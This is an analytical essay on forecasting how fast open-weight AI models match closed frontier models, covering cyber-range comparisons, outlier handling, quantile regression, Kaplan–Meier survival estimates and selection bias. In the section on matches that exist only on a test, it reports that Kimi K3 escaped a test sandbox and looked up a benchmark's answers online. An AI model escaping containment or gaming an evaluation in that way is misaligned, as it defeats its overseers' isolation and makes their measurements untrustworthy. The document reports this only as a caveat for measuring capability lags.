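AISI's comparison used Mythos 5, which came out two months after Mythos Preview, rather than Mythos Preview itself. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks, and it scored less than one point higher on CyberGym (83.8% against 83.1%). So a model that performs like Mythos 5 on a cyber range would probably perform at least as well as Mythos Preview there. If so, open-weight models reached Mythos Preview's level by 4 November, 211 days (just under seven months) after its announcement.

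The inference applies only to work on simulated networks. AISI did not test exploit development. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro could therefore match Mythos 5 on the simulated networks and still fall short on ExploitBench.

The forecasts score differently under each meaning of "matched". In the table, "too slow" means that the match came before the forecast window opened.

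| Meaning of "matched" | Match | Anthropic | Lambert | Citizen Hacker | Teortaxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's score on CyberGym | August 2026 | Too slow | Too slow | Right on one of three tests | Too slow |
| Similar abilities, in Anthropic's judgement | August 2026 | Too slow | Too slow | Right in spirit | Too slow |
| Performance like Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges | November 2026 | Right | Right | Right in spirit | Right |
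| Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's cyber index | Not by 16 October 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Mythos Preview's scores on all three Citizen Hacker tests | One of three by August 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The "too slow" verdicts on Lambert's forecasts are less certain than the others because he counts from when a lab has a working model internally. If Anthropic had a working version of Mythos Preview by February, a match in August falls within his forecast range of 6 to 18 months.

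Anthropic's forecast could also be read as covering any other developer, not only developers of open-weight models. On that reading, six months was far too long, because GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within the month. It is three points lower on Epoch AI's cyber index, and some commentators considered the two equal on a range of benchmarks. The capability spread to a second closed developer in weeks but took four to seven months or more to reach downloadable models, a difference that a single figure for "proliferation" does not show.

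Wide windows are also easier to hit. To compare the forecasts fairly, suppose that Anthropic, Lambert and Teortaxes had each spread 80% of their probability evenly across their windows, though none of them stated such a number. Teortaxes would then have given a match in November a probability of 40%, Anthropic 13% and Lambert 7%. Teortaxes's forecast is clearly the best if AISI's ranges are the test. If CyberGym is the test, the narrow window has no advantage, because August is outside all three windows.

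The Brier score is the usual way to score a stated probability. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Citizen Hacker's 85% forecast will score (1 − 0.85)², or 0.02, if the event happens and 0.72 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way. Passing CyberGym in August doesn't settle which score applies, because the forecast also required a match in science questions and software engineering. One event is also poor evidence about a forecaster's calibration, since even a well-calibrated forecaster who gives 85% should be wrong roughly one time in seven.

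### Did either method do better?

The four forecasts mix methods too much to compare the methods clearly. One can instead calculate what each method would have predicted for Mythos Preview from lags that had already occurred by April 2026. The cyber lags in the table come from AISI's internal tests, whose results outsiders did not see until July.

| Method | Lag used | Predicted match |
|---|---|---|
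| Analogue | o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1, 4.3 months | Mid-August 2026 |
| Analogue | o1-preview to R1-0528, 8.5 months | Late December 2026 |
| Analogue | GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 405B, 16 months | August 2027 |
| Pooled | Epoch AI's first general average, 3.5 months | Late July 2026 |
| Pooled | AISI's cyber lags from 2025, 6 to 10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| Pooled, allowing for the jump | 7 months plus 6 to 10 months | May to September 2027 |

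The last row applies the pooled trend most literally. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, closed models on the trend would have reached its level in November 2026, and open-weight models would have followed 6 to 10 months later, the latest dates in the table. Those dates were too late for CyberGym and, if Mythos 5 stands in for Mythos Preview, for AISI's ranges too. Open-weight models did not improve steadily along the old trend. On ExploitBench, their best score rose from 24% for GLM-5.2 in June to 32% for Kimi K3 in July and 54% for GLM-5.3 in August.

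Without that row, neither method is clearly more accurate, and results differ more within each method than between the two. R1's lag predicts the CyberGym match almost to the day, and AISI's earlier cyber lags give a range that includes the November date. But a forecast that used GPT-4 as the analogue would have been about nine months too late, even measured against the November date, and one that used the general average would have predicted a match when Kimi K3 was still far behind.

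The ranking of the forecasts depends mostly on the choice of test. Switching from CyberGym to AISI's ranges moves the date of the match by almost three months, which is enough to make three wrong forecasts right and change which row of the table looks best. For a fair comparison of their methods, forecasters have to name the test and the passing score in advance. Of the four, only Citizen Hacker did so, but its curves address a slightly different question from the one it posed.

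Size mattered less than Lambert had feared. According to Maier, Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as the largest open-weight models he had described in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about the same size and differs mainly in having had more reinforcement learning. Developers closed part of the size gap within months and made up for much of the rest with further training. Reasoning from comparable cases can take such facts into account, but the facts available in April supported forecasting a longer wait.

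Pooled trends did no better at forecasting the lag in general capability. One trend line projected a lag of zero for 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

AISI is more willing to make forecasts than it was in July. Faisal reports that in December it said today's closed frontier is likely to reach open weights during 2027. That is more credible than it would have been in July, because at least one open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has now matched the spring's jump on the ranges. Scoring the new forecast will again require deciding which closed model and which test represent the frontier.

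## What should a forecaster do with outliers?

A single release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, determined when open-weight models caught up on AISI's cyber ranges. Weaker open-weight models released in the same months did not affect the date. A capability becomes downloadable as soon as one open-weight model has it, and people who want to use it will download that model, not an average one. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Those exploits would have worked however poorly other open-weight models scored on average.

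Few models change the forecast date. The tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* covered 324 open-weight models up to June 2026, and only 23 of them (7%) beat every earlier open-weight model. Those 23 models had lags ranging from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3.

Analysts often remove outliers, the points far from the rest, because they may be errors. But in forecasting the spread of AI capabilities, removing exceptional models removes the event being forecast. Keeping every outlier is also risky, because some exceptional scores are errors and some exceptional lags will not recur.

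### Three lines through the same scores

A least-squares line through the scores of all open-weight models estimates when a typical one will reach a given level, not when the first one will.

Quantile regression can follow the top of the range instead. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used it on about 7,000 models to estimate what score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of training compute. If *r* is a model's score minus the height of the line, the method minimizes the sum of

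max(τr, (τ − 1)r),

where τ is the share of models that should lie below the line. Zhang and colleagues set τ at 0.98. A model one point above the line then adds 0.98 to the sum, and a model one point below adds only 0.02, so the line rises until about 2% of models are above it. Their horizontal axis is compute, but a forecaster could put release dates there.

The third option is to fit a line to record-setting releases only, which estimates the best score available at each date.

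An invented example shows how much the three answers can differ. Suppose developers release 20 open-weight models at the end of every quarter. Their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the average rises 3 points a quarter. A closed model has just scored 20 points above the current average.

| Method | What it estimates | Time until a match |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all models | When the average new model matches | 20 months |
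| Quantile regression at 98% | When one new model in 50 matches | About 10 months |
| Records only | When the first model matches | About 12 months |

The last figure depends on how many models are released, but the other two rows do not. With 20 releases a quarter, the chance that at least one model has matched is 29% after nine months and 77% after twelve. A match becomes more likely than not within nine months if there are 60 releases a quarter, and within fifteen months if there are only 5.

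Zhang and colleagues reject fitting a line to the highest scores because the expected maximum rises with the number of models, even if the models are no better on average. The fit therefore mixes real progress with the number of attempts. That is a good objection for a developer who wants to know what a competent team can reliably achieve. It is much weaker for someone forecasting when a capability will become available, because more attempts do make the first match come sooner. But extending a line through past record scores assumes that about as many developers will keep making serious attempts.

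The tracker's 23 records are also too many to be just luck. If 324 models of unchanging quality came out in random order, the expected number of records would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/324, or about 6.

### Records that are not real

A wrong score can easily distort a trend fitted to record scores. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a small model, Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks and 48% on hard mathematics problems. The next-best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. They did not investigate the cause, but Zhang and colleagues note that such isolated spikes can come from training too closely to a benchmark or from leaked test questions.

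A false record adds a point that should not be on the list and hides later genuine records until a model beats the inflated score. In a list of models built on that base, a real advance from 36% to 60% on the reasoning tasks would not have counted as a record.

The tracker's author manually removed one record that the tracker's rule had produced. Solar Mini, a model from early 2024, ranked above stronger open-weight models of the time, such as Mixtral 8x7B, because the index now uses much harder tests. Models from that period score close to the bottom of the scale, where their order is mostly noise.

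Even the tracker's shortest lag depends on the choice of index and its version. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published in April, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 52 points and Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, had 54. V4 Pro was therefore not a record at the time, but it became one on the later version that the tracker used in June. On Epoch AI's index, V4 Pro is also below Kimi K2.6, and V4 Pro's lag is eight and a half months instead of 2.2 months. In a LessWrong post, Haselhorst applied the records-only approach to Epoch AI's index and got a noticeably different curve from one based on the Artificial Analysis index.

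A sensible precaution is to count a record only if the model beats the old record by more than the measurement error or also leads on a second index. DeepSeek V4 Pro would fail the second test. This precaution will sometimes delay recognition of a genuine record.

### The average lag and Amazon Ergo

Outliers affect averages of lags as well as lines through scores. Raschka gives release-day lags for five major open-weight models:

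| Model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The mean lag is 107 days and the median, the middle value, is 95. Removing Ergo, which was 175 days behind, lowers the mean by 17 days to 90. In general, removing a case with lag *x* from *n* cases lowers the mean by (x − mean)/(n − 1), which here is (175 − 107)/4. The median is less sensitive to extreme values. If Ergo had been 400 days behind, the mean would have been 152 days and the median still 95.

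The forecaster should exclude Ergo rather than just use the median, because Ergo's release did not make any higher level of general capability downloadable. Ergo scored 323 when its weights came out on 1 December, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had already scored 337 four weeks earlier. Ergo would not belong in a forecast of when the next level will be downloadable even if its lag had been an ordinary 90 days.

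Ergo does belong in a forecast of the best *American* open-weight model, since it led that group. A company or government agency that can't use Chinese models might need that forecast. But excluding the three Chinese models leaves only two lags, 71 and 175 days, which are too few and too far apart for a useful average.

Which releases set records also depends on the capability being measured. GLM-5.3 leads open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index but is not among the record-setting releases in Epoch AI's general data. A forecaster therefore has to define the question before deciding which releases are outliers.

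### How much one release bends a trend

DeepSeek-R1 is a slow case or a very fast one depending on the index. In Raschka's data, its lag was the second longest of the five, because the first closed model at its level was o1-preview. On Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, R1 was clearly better than o1-preview, and the first closed model at its level was the full version of o1, released 34 days before R1.

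A fast case's effect on a trend depends on where the case falls in the series. The table uses 14 record-setting releases from Epoch AI's May 2026 data, from Llama 3 70B in April 2024 to Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Each figure is the slope of a least-squares line through the backward-looking lags.

| First release in the series | Number of releases | Change in lag per year | Change without R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
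| Llama 3 70B (April 2024) | 14 | −1.9 months | −2.0 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 11 | +3.0 months | +2.8 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 7 | +3.8 months | +2.3 months |

R1 hardly matters when the series begins before it. When the series begins with R1, leaving it out cuts the slope by about 40%. The reason is in the formula for the slope,

Σ(t<sub>i</sub> − t̄)(L<sub>i</sub> − L̄) / Σ(t<sub>i</sub> − t̄)²,

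where t<sub>i</sub> is a release date, L<sub>i</sub> is its lag, and t̄ and L̄ are the averages. Each lag counts in proportion to how far its date is from the average date. R1 is 55 days from the average date of the longest series but 271 days from that of the shortest. Statisticians call this leverage, and it makes the first and last releases in a short series the ones to check.

Without R1, the evidence that the lag was growing from 2025 onward is weak. The slope of 2.3 months a year has a standard error of about 2 months, so the true slope could easily be zero. With so few releases, even more robust methods are sensitive to whether R1 is included. The Theil–Sen estimator, for example, takes the median of the slopes between all pairs of points, and it gives 3.1 months a year with R1 and 1.3 without.

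The sign changes between the first two rows because of Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2-72B, not the widely discussed R1. These three models had lags of 13 to 15 months, all counted from the release of the original GPT-4, so they are three measurements of one long lead.

A series can also begin near a peak. DeepSeek V3, released less than a month before R1, has the widest gap on the tracker, so a line starting there is likely to slope downward. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to lags on the Artificial Analysis index. Those lags had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and the line wrongly projected a lag of zero for 3 December 2026.

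Dborin checked the projection by repeating the analysis on 18 benchmarks. The average lag across them had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. Much of the improvement on the main index came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately. The outlier here was a benchmark, so looking for unusual models would not have revealed it.

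### Precedents that come easily to mind

Forecasters who use analogues face the same problem before they do any arithmetic, because the first case that comes to mind may be an extreme one. In three studies reported in *The least likely of times*, Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson (2005) asked some people to recall any instance of a kind of event and others to recall an atypical one. Both groups recalled equally atypical instances, but only those asked for any instance then made extreme forecasts of how they would feel about a future event.

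The British Psychological Society's summary suggests that the other group made more moderate forecasts because they knew their example was extreme. Someone who dreads the dentist because of one bad visit may likewise do better to deliberately recall it as unusually bad.

People can also make the opposite error and neglect unusual cases. *Understanding and Neutralizing the Expense Prediction Bias* reports that a nationally representative sample of American consumers based predictions of their spending on typical expenses and neglected unusual ones. Prompting them to consider unusual expenses raised their predictions. This may be because weekly spending is routine, while the events in the other studies were more distinctive. AI releases seem closer to distinctive events, but neither set of experiments involved forecasting a technical delay.

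To correct either error, a forecaster who thinks of a precedent should look up where its lag falls among those of all the record-setting releases. DeepSeek V3's lag of 9.8 months is the longest of the 23 in the tracker, and V4 Pro's 2.2 months is the shortest. Either could still be the best match for a particular new model, but the forecaster would need a reason to expect another extreme result.

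### Keeping, down-weighting and dropping cases

The reason a case is unusual should determine what happens to it.

| Why the case is unusual | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| It answers a different question | Amazon Ergo, in a forecast for open-weight models from any country | Drop it |
| Its score or date is wrong | Solar Mini's place on the later index | Correct it, or drop it if that is impossible |
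| Its score may be inflated | Benchmaxx-Llama | Give it little weight until someone runs independent tests on private tasks |
| The conditions behind it have changed | Llama 3 70B's 13-month lag behind GPT-4 | Give it less weight |
| It is accurate and could happen again | DeepSeek-R1's 130 days in Raschka's data | Keep it |

A forecaster should not drop a case only because it has a large lag or a high score. The forecaster should choose the rules for handling outliers before seeing how they change the forecast, then publish the result with and without each disputed case. The decision often makes only a small difference to the forecast, even when it is disputed. For example, without Ergo, the mean of Raschka's other four lags is 90 days with R1 at full weight, 84 with it at half weight and 77 without it.

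Dropping a real extreme harms the range more than the central estimate. If the next lag comes from the same process as *n* earlier ones, the probability that it falls outside their range is 2/(n + 1). The four remaining lags run from 64 to 130 days, so the next one has a 40% chance of falling outside that range. Dropping R1 would narrow the range to 64 to 95 days, which excludes the 130-day lag already observed. With the tracker's 23 lags, the probability is only 8%, but the calculation assumes that lags are not trending up or down. A median is therefore a good central estimate, as long as the forecaster still counts the extremes when setting the range.

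### When an outlier signals a lasting change

An outlier can also be the first case of a new pattern, and then the forecaster should give older releases less weight. The best sign of a new pattern is similar results from other developers. Zhang and colleagues observe that several independent models usually reproduce a broadly useful advance, while a spike caused by leaked questions tends to stay isolated.

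R1 passes this test. It scores 139.9 in Epoch AI's May 2026 data. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reached 139.7 in April 2025, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached 140.8 that August. Three developers reached about the same level within seven months, so R1's score was not a fluke.

It is too early to say the same about the size of Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts it at almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as large as Kimi K3, but it comes from the same company, so it is weak evidence that other developers will build open-weight models that large.

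Quantile regression is a more formal check. If a line meant to sit above 98% of models is still correct, about one of the next 50 models should land above it. If the models are independent, four or more would do so by chance less than 2% of the time. But many open-weight models are modified versions of the same base, so counting developers is safer than counting models. When Zhang and colleagues fitted lines to one period and tested them on the next, the share of models below the line stayed within two percentage points of the target on four of six benchmarks. On hard mathematics, too many new models landed above the line, especially in the earliest comparison. Such an excess suggests that the old line needs refitting.

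Waiting for confirmation takes time that a forecaster may not have. Qwen3-235B came out 99 days after R1, which is longer than Kimi K3's lag in Raschka's data. Until a second developer confirms the change, the forecaster can give two forecasts, one that treats the outlier as a one-off and one that treats it as a new pattern, with a probability for each.

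## How does looking only at successful cases bias the forecast?

A forecaster can at least see an outlier and decide what to do with it. Other cases never reach a table of lags, because a lag has a length only after someone has released a closed model and someone else has matched it with an open-weight one. If the missing cases differ from the recorded ones, the average will be wrong. Four kinds of selection matter most:

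| What happens to the data | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| They leave out open gaps | The lag looks too short |
| They leave out replication attempts that stopped short | Catching up looks easier and more certain than it is |
| They leave out closed models that nobody released | The lag looks too short, if the clock should start when the capability first exists |
| They include benchmarks that open-weight developers trained towards | The lag looks too short |

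All four make open-weight developers look faster than they are. Luck in test scores often makes them look slower than they are, and so does a developer's decision to hold back something it has already built.

### Gaps that have not closed yet

On Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026, GLM-5.3 had closed the gap to GPT-5.4 after a little over five months, while the gaps to GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview were still open after about six months. Averaging only the closed gaps gives about five months, but that average rests on one case and leaves out the two longer gaps.

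News of a record can also obscure gaps that haven't closed. In July, Kimi K3 set a new best for open-weight models on cyber tasks but could not solve the hardest levels of ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A table of lags could include the levels that Kimi K3 solved, but not any harder ones that closed models had already solved.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, because they know only a minimum survival time for those patients. The Kaplan–Meier method uses that minimum, and it works equally well for lags.

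In an invented example, four of six gaps closed after 3, 4, 5 and 6 months, and the other two are still open at 8 and 10 months. The closed gaps average 4.5 months. Including the open gaps at their present ages raises the average to 6 months, which is still too low because the open gaps will get longer.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate instead asks, each time a gap closes, what share of the gaps that had lasted until then closed at that point. The share of gaps that last beyond time *t* is

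S(t) = Π (1 − d<sub>i</sub>/n<sub>i</sub>),

where n<sub>i</sub> is the number of gaps still open and under observation just before closing time *i*, d<sub>i</sub> is the number that close then, and Π means multiplying the terms for every closing time up to *t*.

| Month | Open just before | Close | Share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
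| 5 | 4 | 1 | 67% × 3/4 = 50% |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 50% × 2/3 = 33% |

A third of gaps therefore last beyond six months, longer than any closed gap. The average comes from the area under this curve. All gaps last the first three months, 83% last through the fourth, 67% through the fifth, 50% through the sixth, and 33% through the next four. The area up to month ten is 3 + 0.83 + 0.67 + 0.50 + 1.33, or about 6.3 months. The full average is higher because this leaves out any time after month ten.

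How much higher the estimate should be depends on what we assume happens after month ten, where there are no data. If gaps closed at a constant rate, the estimate would be the total waiting time divided by the number of closings, or 36/4 = 9 months. A constant rate fits poorly here, since nothing closed before month three, but the calculation shows how much the estimate can change.

The method is more useful when some gaps are young. Suppose a seventh gap is 4.5 months old and still open. It counts among the open gaps at months 3 and 4, then drops out of the calculation because nobody knows whether it will still be open after month 5. The share lasting beyond six months becomes 36%. Treating the young gap as if it had lasted six months would give 43%.

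The curve also gives a forecast for a gap that is already some months old. In the original example, 67% of gaps last beyond four months and 33% beyond six, so a gap that has reached four months has an even chance of lasting beyond six.

Six cases still leave great uncertainty, because two long gaps out of six are compatible with a true share from about 4% to 78%. The calculation also assumes that the open gaps are no harder to close than the others were at the same age. That assumption fails if, for example, the remaining gaps are all in exploit development and developers have decided not to publish that skill. The true curve would then stay high for longer than the estimated one.

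Leaving out gaps that haven't closed yet can even create a false trend. Suppose open-weight developers take 3, 6 or 9 months to match a closed model, equally often, and this never changes. For closed models released a year ago, every gap has closed and the average is 6 months. For those released seven months ago, only the 3- and 6-month gaps have closed, so the average is 4.5 months. For those released four months ago, only the 3-month gaps have closed, so the average is 3 months. The lag therefore seems to have halved in eight months.

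The analysis of 17 benchmarks avoids this false trend because it measures lags by looking backward, but a forecast of how long today's gaps will last still has to include those that haven't closed yet.

### The winner's curse at a threshold

Any test score is partly luck, and the first model to cross a threshold is more likely than most to have had good luck. This is a form of the winner's curse, named after auctions where the winner tends to be a bidder who overestimated the prize. The effect favours whichever side has more models in the test.

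Suppose the threshold is 50% and several models have a true ability of 48%. If measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, each model has about a 25% chance of scoring 50% or more. If testers run four such closed models and one such open-weight model, the chance that at least one closed model reaches the threshold is 69%, compared with 25% for the open-weight model. Closed models are therefore often recorded as reaching the threshold too early, while the open-weight side has to wait for a better model or a luckier test.

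If ten closed models and three open-weight models have equal ability, and their scores have an error of 2.5 index points, the highest-scoring closed model will on average appear 3.8 points too high and the highest-scoring open-weight model 2.1 points too high. How many months this adds to the lag depends on the speed of progress. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for the closed frontier, the 1.7-point difference adds about a month and a half.

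Benchmarks usually do test more closed models, so the bias probably lengthens most published lags. It would shorten the lag on a benchmark where testers run hundreds of open-weight variants and a few closed models. Testers also run some models several times. Epoch AI's data from May 2026 include Claude Opus 4.6 in at least five configurations, with different limits on how long it could reason. More reasoning can improve a score, so luck doesn't fully explain the best of the five results, but a lucky high score is more likely in five attempts than in one.

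Repeating the test helps because a lucky score tends to fall on the second try. A forecaster can wait for a retest to confirm that a system has crossed the threshold before recording the start or end of the measured period, and should apply the same rule to both.

### Matches that exist only on a test

An open-weight model trained towards a benchmark can end the measured lag without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Lags are shorter on public benchmarks than on private ones, which is consistent with this. Developers also choose which results to publish, and they have little reason to publish bad ones. In the benchmark analysis, about 70% of the scores for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, came from developers' own technical reports.

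A model can also find the answers during the test. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and looked up a benchmark's answers online. If a score obtained this way is used to mark when a model caught up, the measured lag will be too short, even if the testers recorded the score accurately.

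One false match can considerably change a small dataset. If the 3-month gap in the survival example had been wrongly recorded as closed and was still open after nine months, the share of gaps lasting beyond six months would rise from a third to a half, and the average within the first ten months would rise from 6.3 to 7.5 months.

Closed developers can also train towards tests, which lengthens the measured lag by moving its start date earlier. The evidence suggests that open-weight developers gain more from this on public benchmarks.

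### Why GPT-NeoX stopped at 20 billion parameters

Failed attempts to match a model are hard to study because most developers have no reason to write about them. EleutherAI, a group made up mostly of volunteers from outside academic AI research, is an exception. It began in July 2020 to build a public replication of GPT-3, according to the paper *EleutherAI* (2022). In an account of its first year, the group describes a deal in which the cloud company CoreWeave would supply enough chips to train a model of GPT-3's size. Neither side would pay the other, and EleutherAI would publish the weights.

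The largest model from this effort was GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. When the group published the model's weights in February 2022, it was the largest language model that anyone could freely download, but it was less capable than GPT-3.

EleutherAI's account of the following period gives several reasons why the group went no further. A global chip shortage had halted the project for months. The new cluster performed badly until the team fixed it through two weeks of trial and error. The training run then crashed more than once because people forgot to clear its storage. After the release, several leaders left for other jobs and the remaining members worked mainly on projects elsewhere, which left less and less activity to attract anyone back.

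By the time the group reorganised in late 2022, other developers had released larger models, including one of GPT-3's size. Members felt that "the torch had been passed" and turned to studying how language models work, which was the reason they had wanted GPT-3-like models. The group stopped partly because it lacked chips and people, and partly because it no longer needed to continue.

It is hard to say whether the team could have succeeded. Sid Black, one of the main contributors, told Cottier there was a 40–50% chance that the team had enough talent and lacked only the compute. Cottier thought this was overconfident, but he still gave the team a more than 20% chance of matching GPT-3 by February 2022 if it had had enough compute from the start. A model with 20 billion parameters could have been enough in principle. Cottier later estimated that one with about 15 billion could match GPT-3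 if it were trained on around a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than the 400 billion used to train GPT-NeoX-20B.

Leaving out GPT-NeoX makes attempts to match a model seem more likely to succeed, although it doesn't change GPT-3's lag, which ended when Meta released OPT-175B. Suppose two developers are trying to match a new model, each with an independent 50% chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 75%, but a forecaster who has looked only at successful projects may think a match is certain.

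Counting GPT-NeoX as a failure would also be wrong. Survival analysis can instead record the attempt as unfinished after 19 months, just as it counts an open gap up to its present age. But the chip shortage that stopped the project would also have slowed it had it continued, so this method probably still makes the attempt look too promising.

### Developers that could publish and don't

When a developer has built a model but not released its weights, the lack of an open-weight version is even weaker evidence of inability. Cottier identified nine other GPT-3-like models that came before OPT-175B, and none of their developers made the weights widely accessible. Their decision to withhold the weights, rather than a lack of capability, delayed the spread to downloadable models.

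Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, but it offered Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, only as a service. In Epoch AI's May data, Muse Spark scored 155.1, within 0.2 points of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. The best open-weight model scored 151.6. The intervals around these scores overlap, but if the ranking is right, publishing Muse Spark's weights would have brought open-weight models closer to the frontier in April.

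Moonshot made a more limited choice with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It published the weights, but first removed some of what the model could have learned. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights are available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The company wanted to avoid weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

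Maier explains that Kimi's hacking skill had risen steadily during later training, although nobody was aiming for it. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. Its internal test then measured how often a model could turn a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel into a working exploit within three attempts.

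| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal lowered the released model's score by 9.5 points, much less than the 47.7 points by which the model still beat Kimi K3. It also made little difference to what people could download. With thresholds every five points, the released model crossed 80% but not 85%, while the unfiltered version would have crossed both 85% and 90%. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which Constantin also describes as an open model, crossed 85%. Among these models, Moonshot's decision therefore left only the 90% threshold uncrossed.

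Nobody could download a model that had crossed that threshold, so a defender should treat the gap as still open. But a forecaster shouldn't treat the threshold as a technical barrier, because Moonshot already had a version that could cross it, and another developer with the same ability and fewer reservations could release such a model at once. Forecasters should therefore estimate separately how long a developer needs to build a capability and how willing it is to publish it.

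### Closed models that nobody can use

Unreleased closed models affect the start of the lag. Epoch AI's table lists AI Co-Mathematician, a Google DeepMind system announced in May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no index score. Without a score, it cannot mark the start of a lag, however capable it is.

The effect on past lags could be large. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier, and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier, if they had hurried. Counting from the earlier date would lengthen GPT-3's lag from 23 months to 27.

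Delaying a model's release can also make rivals seem faster than they are. Suppose a company develops a capability in January and releases it in July, and an open-weight developer working independently matches it in October. The recorded lag, counted from release, is three months, but the developer was nine months behind. A forecaster who uses the three-month figure to predict how soon others can reproduce an advance after it first exists will greatly overestimate their speed.

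The July date is the right one for preparation time. Unreleased models are a problem mainly if companies hold back the capabilities that are hardest to match. The data would then leave out the gaps that would have lasted longest, and the remaining gaps would be a poor guide if a company later released a model with those capabilities.

### When every case got in by succeeding

Researchers who study organisations call this problem undersampling of failure. Krakovsky (2004) reports that Jerker Denrell, then at Stanford, first thought about it at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders were persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell realised that the same qualities are needed to fail spectacularly.

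He argued that risky strategies tend to produce very good or very bad results, while cautious ones produce average results. Companies that do very badly close or change course, and information about what they tried becomes scarce. Anyone who looks at the successful companies will find that taking risks is correlated with success, even if it doesn't improve results on average.

Suppose twenty developers try to match a closed model with a cheap shortcut, and five succeed, each in four months. Another twenty use a slower, established method, and fifteen succeed, each in eight months. A forecaster who draws analogues only from the successes would see that the shortcut takes half the time, but not that it fails three times as often. DeepSeek-R1 is a well-documented success with a cheap method, and a forecaster who relies on it needs to know how many developers tried something similar and failed.

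More cases do not remove the bias if they are all selected in the same way. If each of the six gaps in the survival example appeared 100 times, 400 would be closed and 200 open. The average of the closed gaps would still be 4.5 months, but its 95% interval would narrow to 4.4 to 4.6. The Kaplan–Meier average for the first ten months would still be 6.3, so the forecaster would be more confident in an estimate that is too low. The roughly 110 datapoints in the benchmark analysis have the same limitation when used for forecasts, because each was included only once an open-weight model had crossed a threshold.

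Research on the spread of new products and practices had the same problem on a much larger scale. Everett Rogers, in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983), called it a pro-innovation bias. The field began with very profitable farming innovations, such as hybrid corn in Iowa. Organisations that wanted to promote an innovation often paid for the research, and researchers who chose their own topics tended to pick innovations that were spreading quickly. Rejected innovations left few traces to study. By the 1980s the field had more than 3,000 publications, but Rogers thought it still knew too much about successes and too little about failures.

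His main remedy was to start collecting data while an innovation is still spreading, at two or more points in time. He also suggested studying an unsuccessful innovation alongside a successful one. For AI capabilities, this means listing each advance by a closed model on the day it appears, before anyone knows whether it will be easy to match, and then following every entry. The list should also record known attempts to match each advance, when and why they stopped, and whether a developer chose not to publish what it had built.

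Rogers found a drawback when he tried this himself. The agency promoting the innovation used his first results to change its strategy, which changed the process he was studying partway through. Forecasts of AI lags could have a similar effect. According to Maier, Moonshot justified releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro partly by saying that it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If developers start to use such a margin as a rule for dangerous skills, they will be setting a minimum lag, and forecasts based on lags from before the rule will be too short.

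## When does a pooled trend mislead?

In June 2026, Dborin extended a straight line through past lags on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that it reached zero at about 3 December. He doubted this forecast, noting that the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. He concluded that, depending on the measure, one could predict either parity by Christmas or a steady five-month lag that might even be growing.

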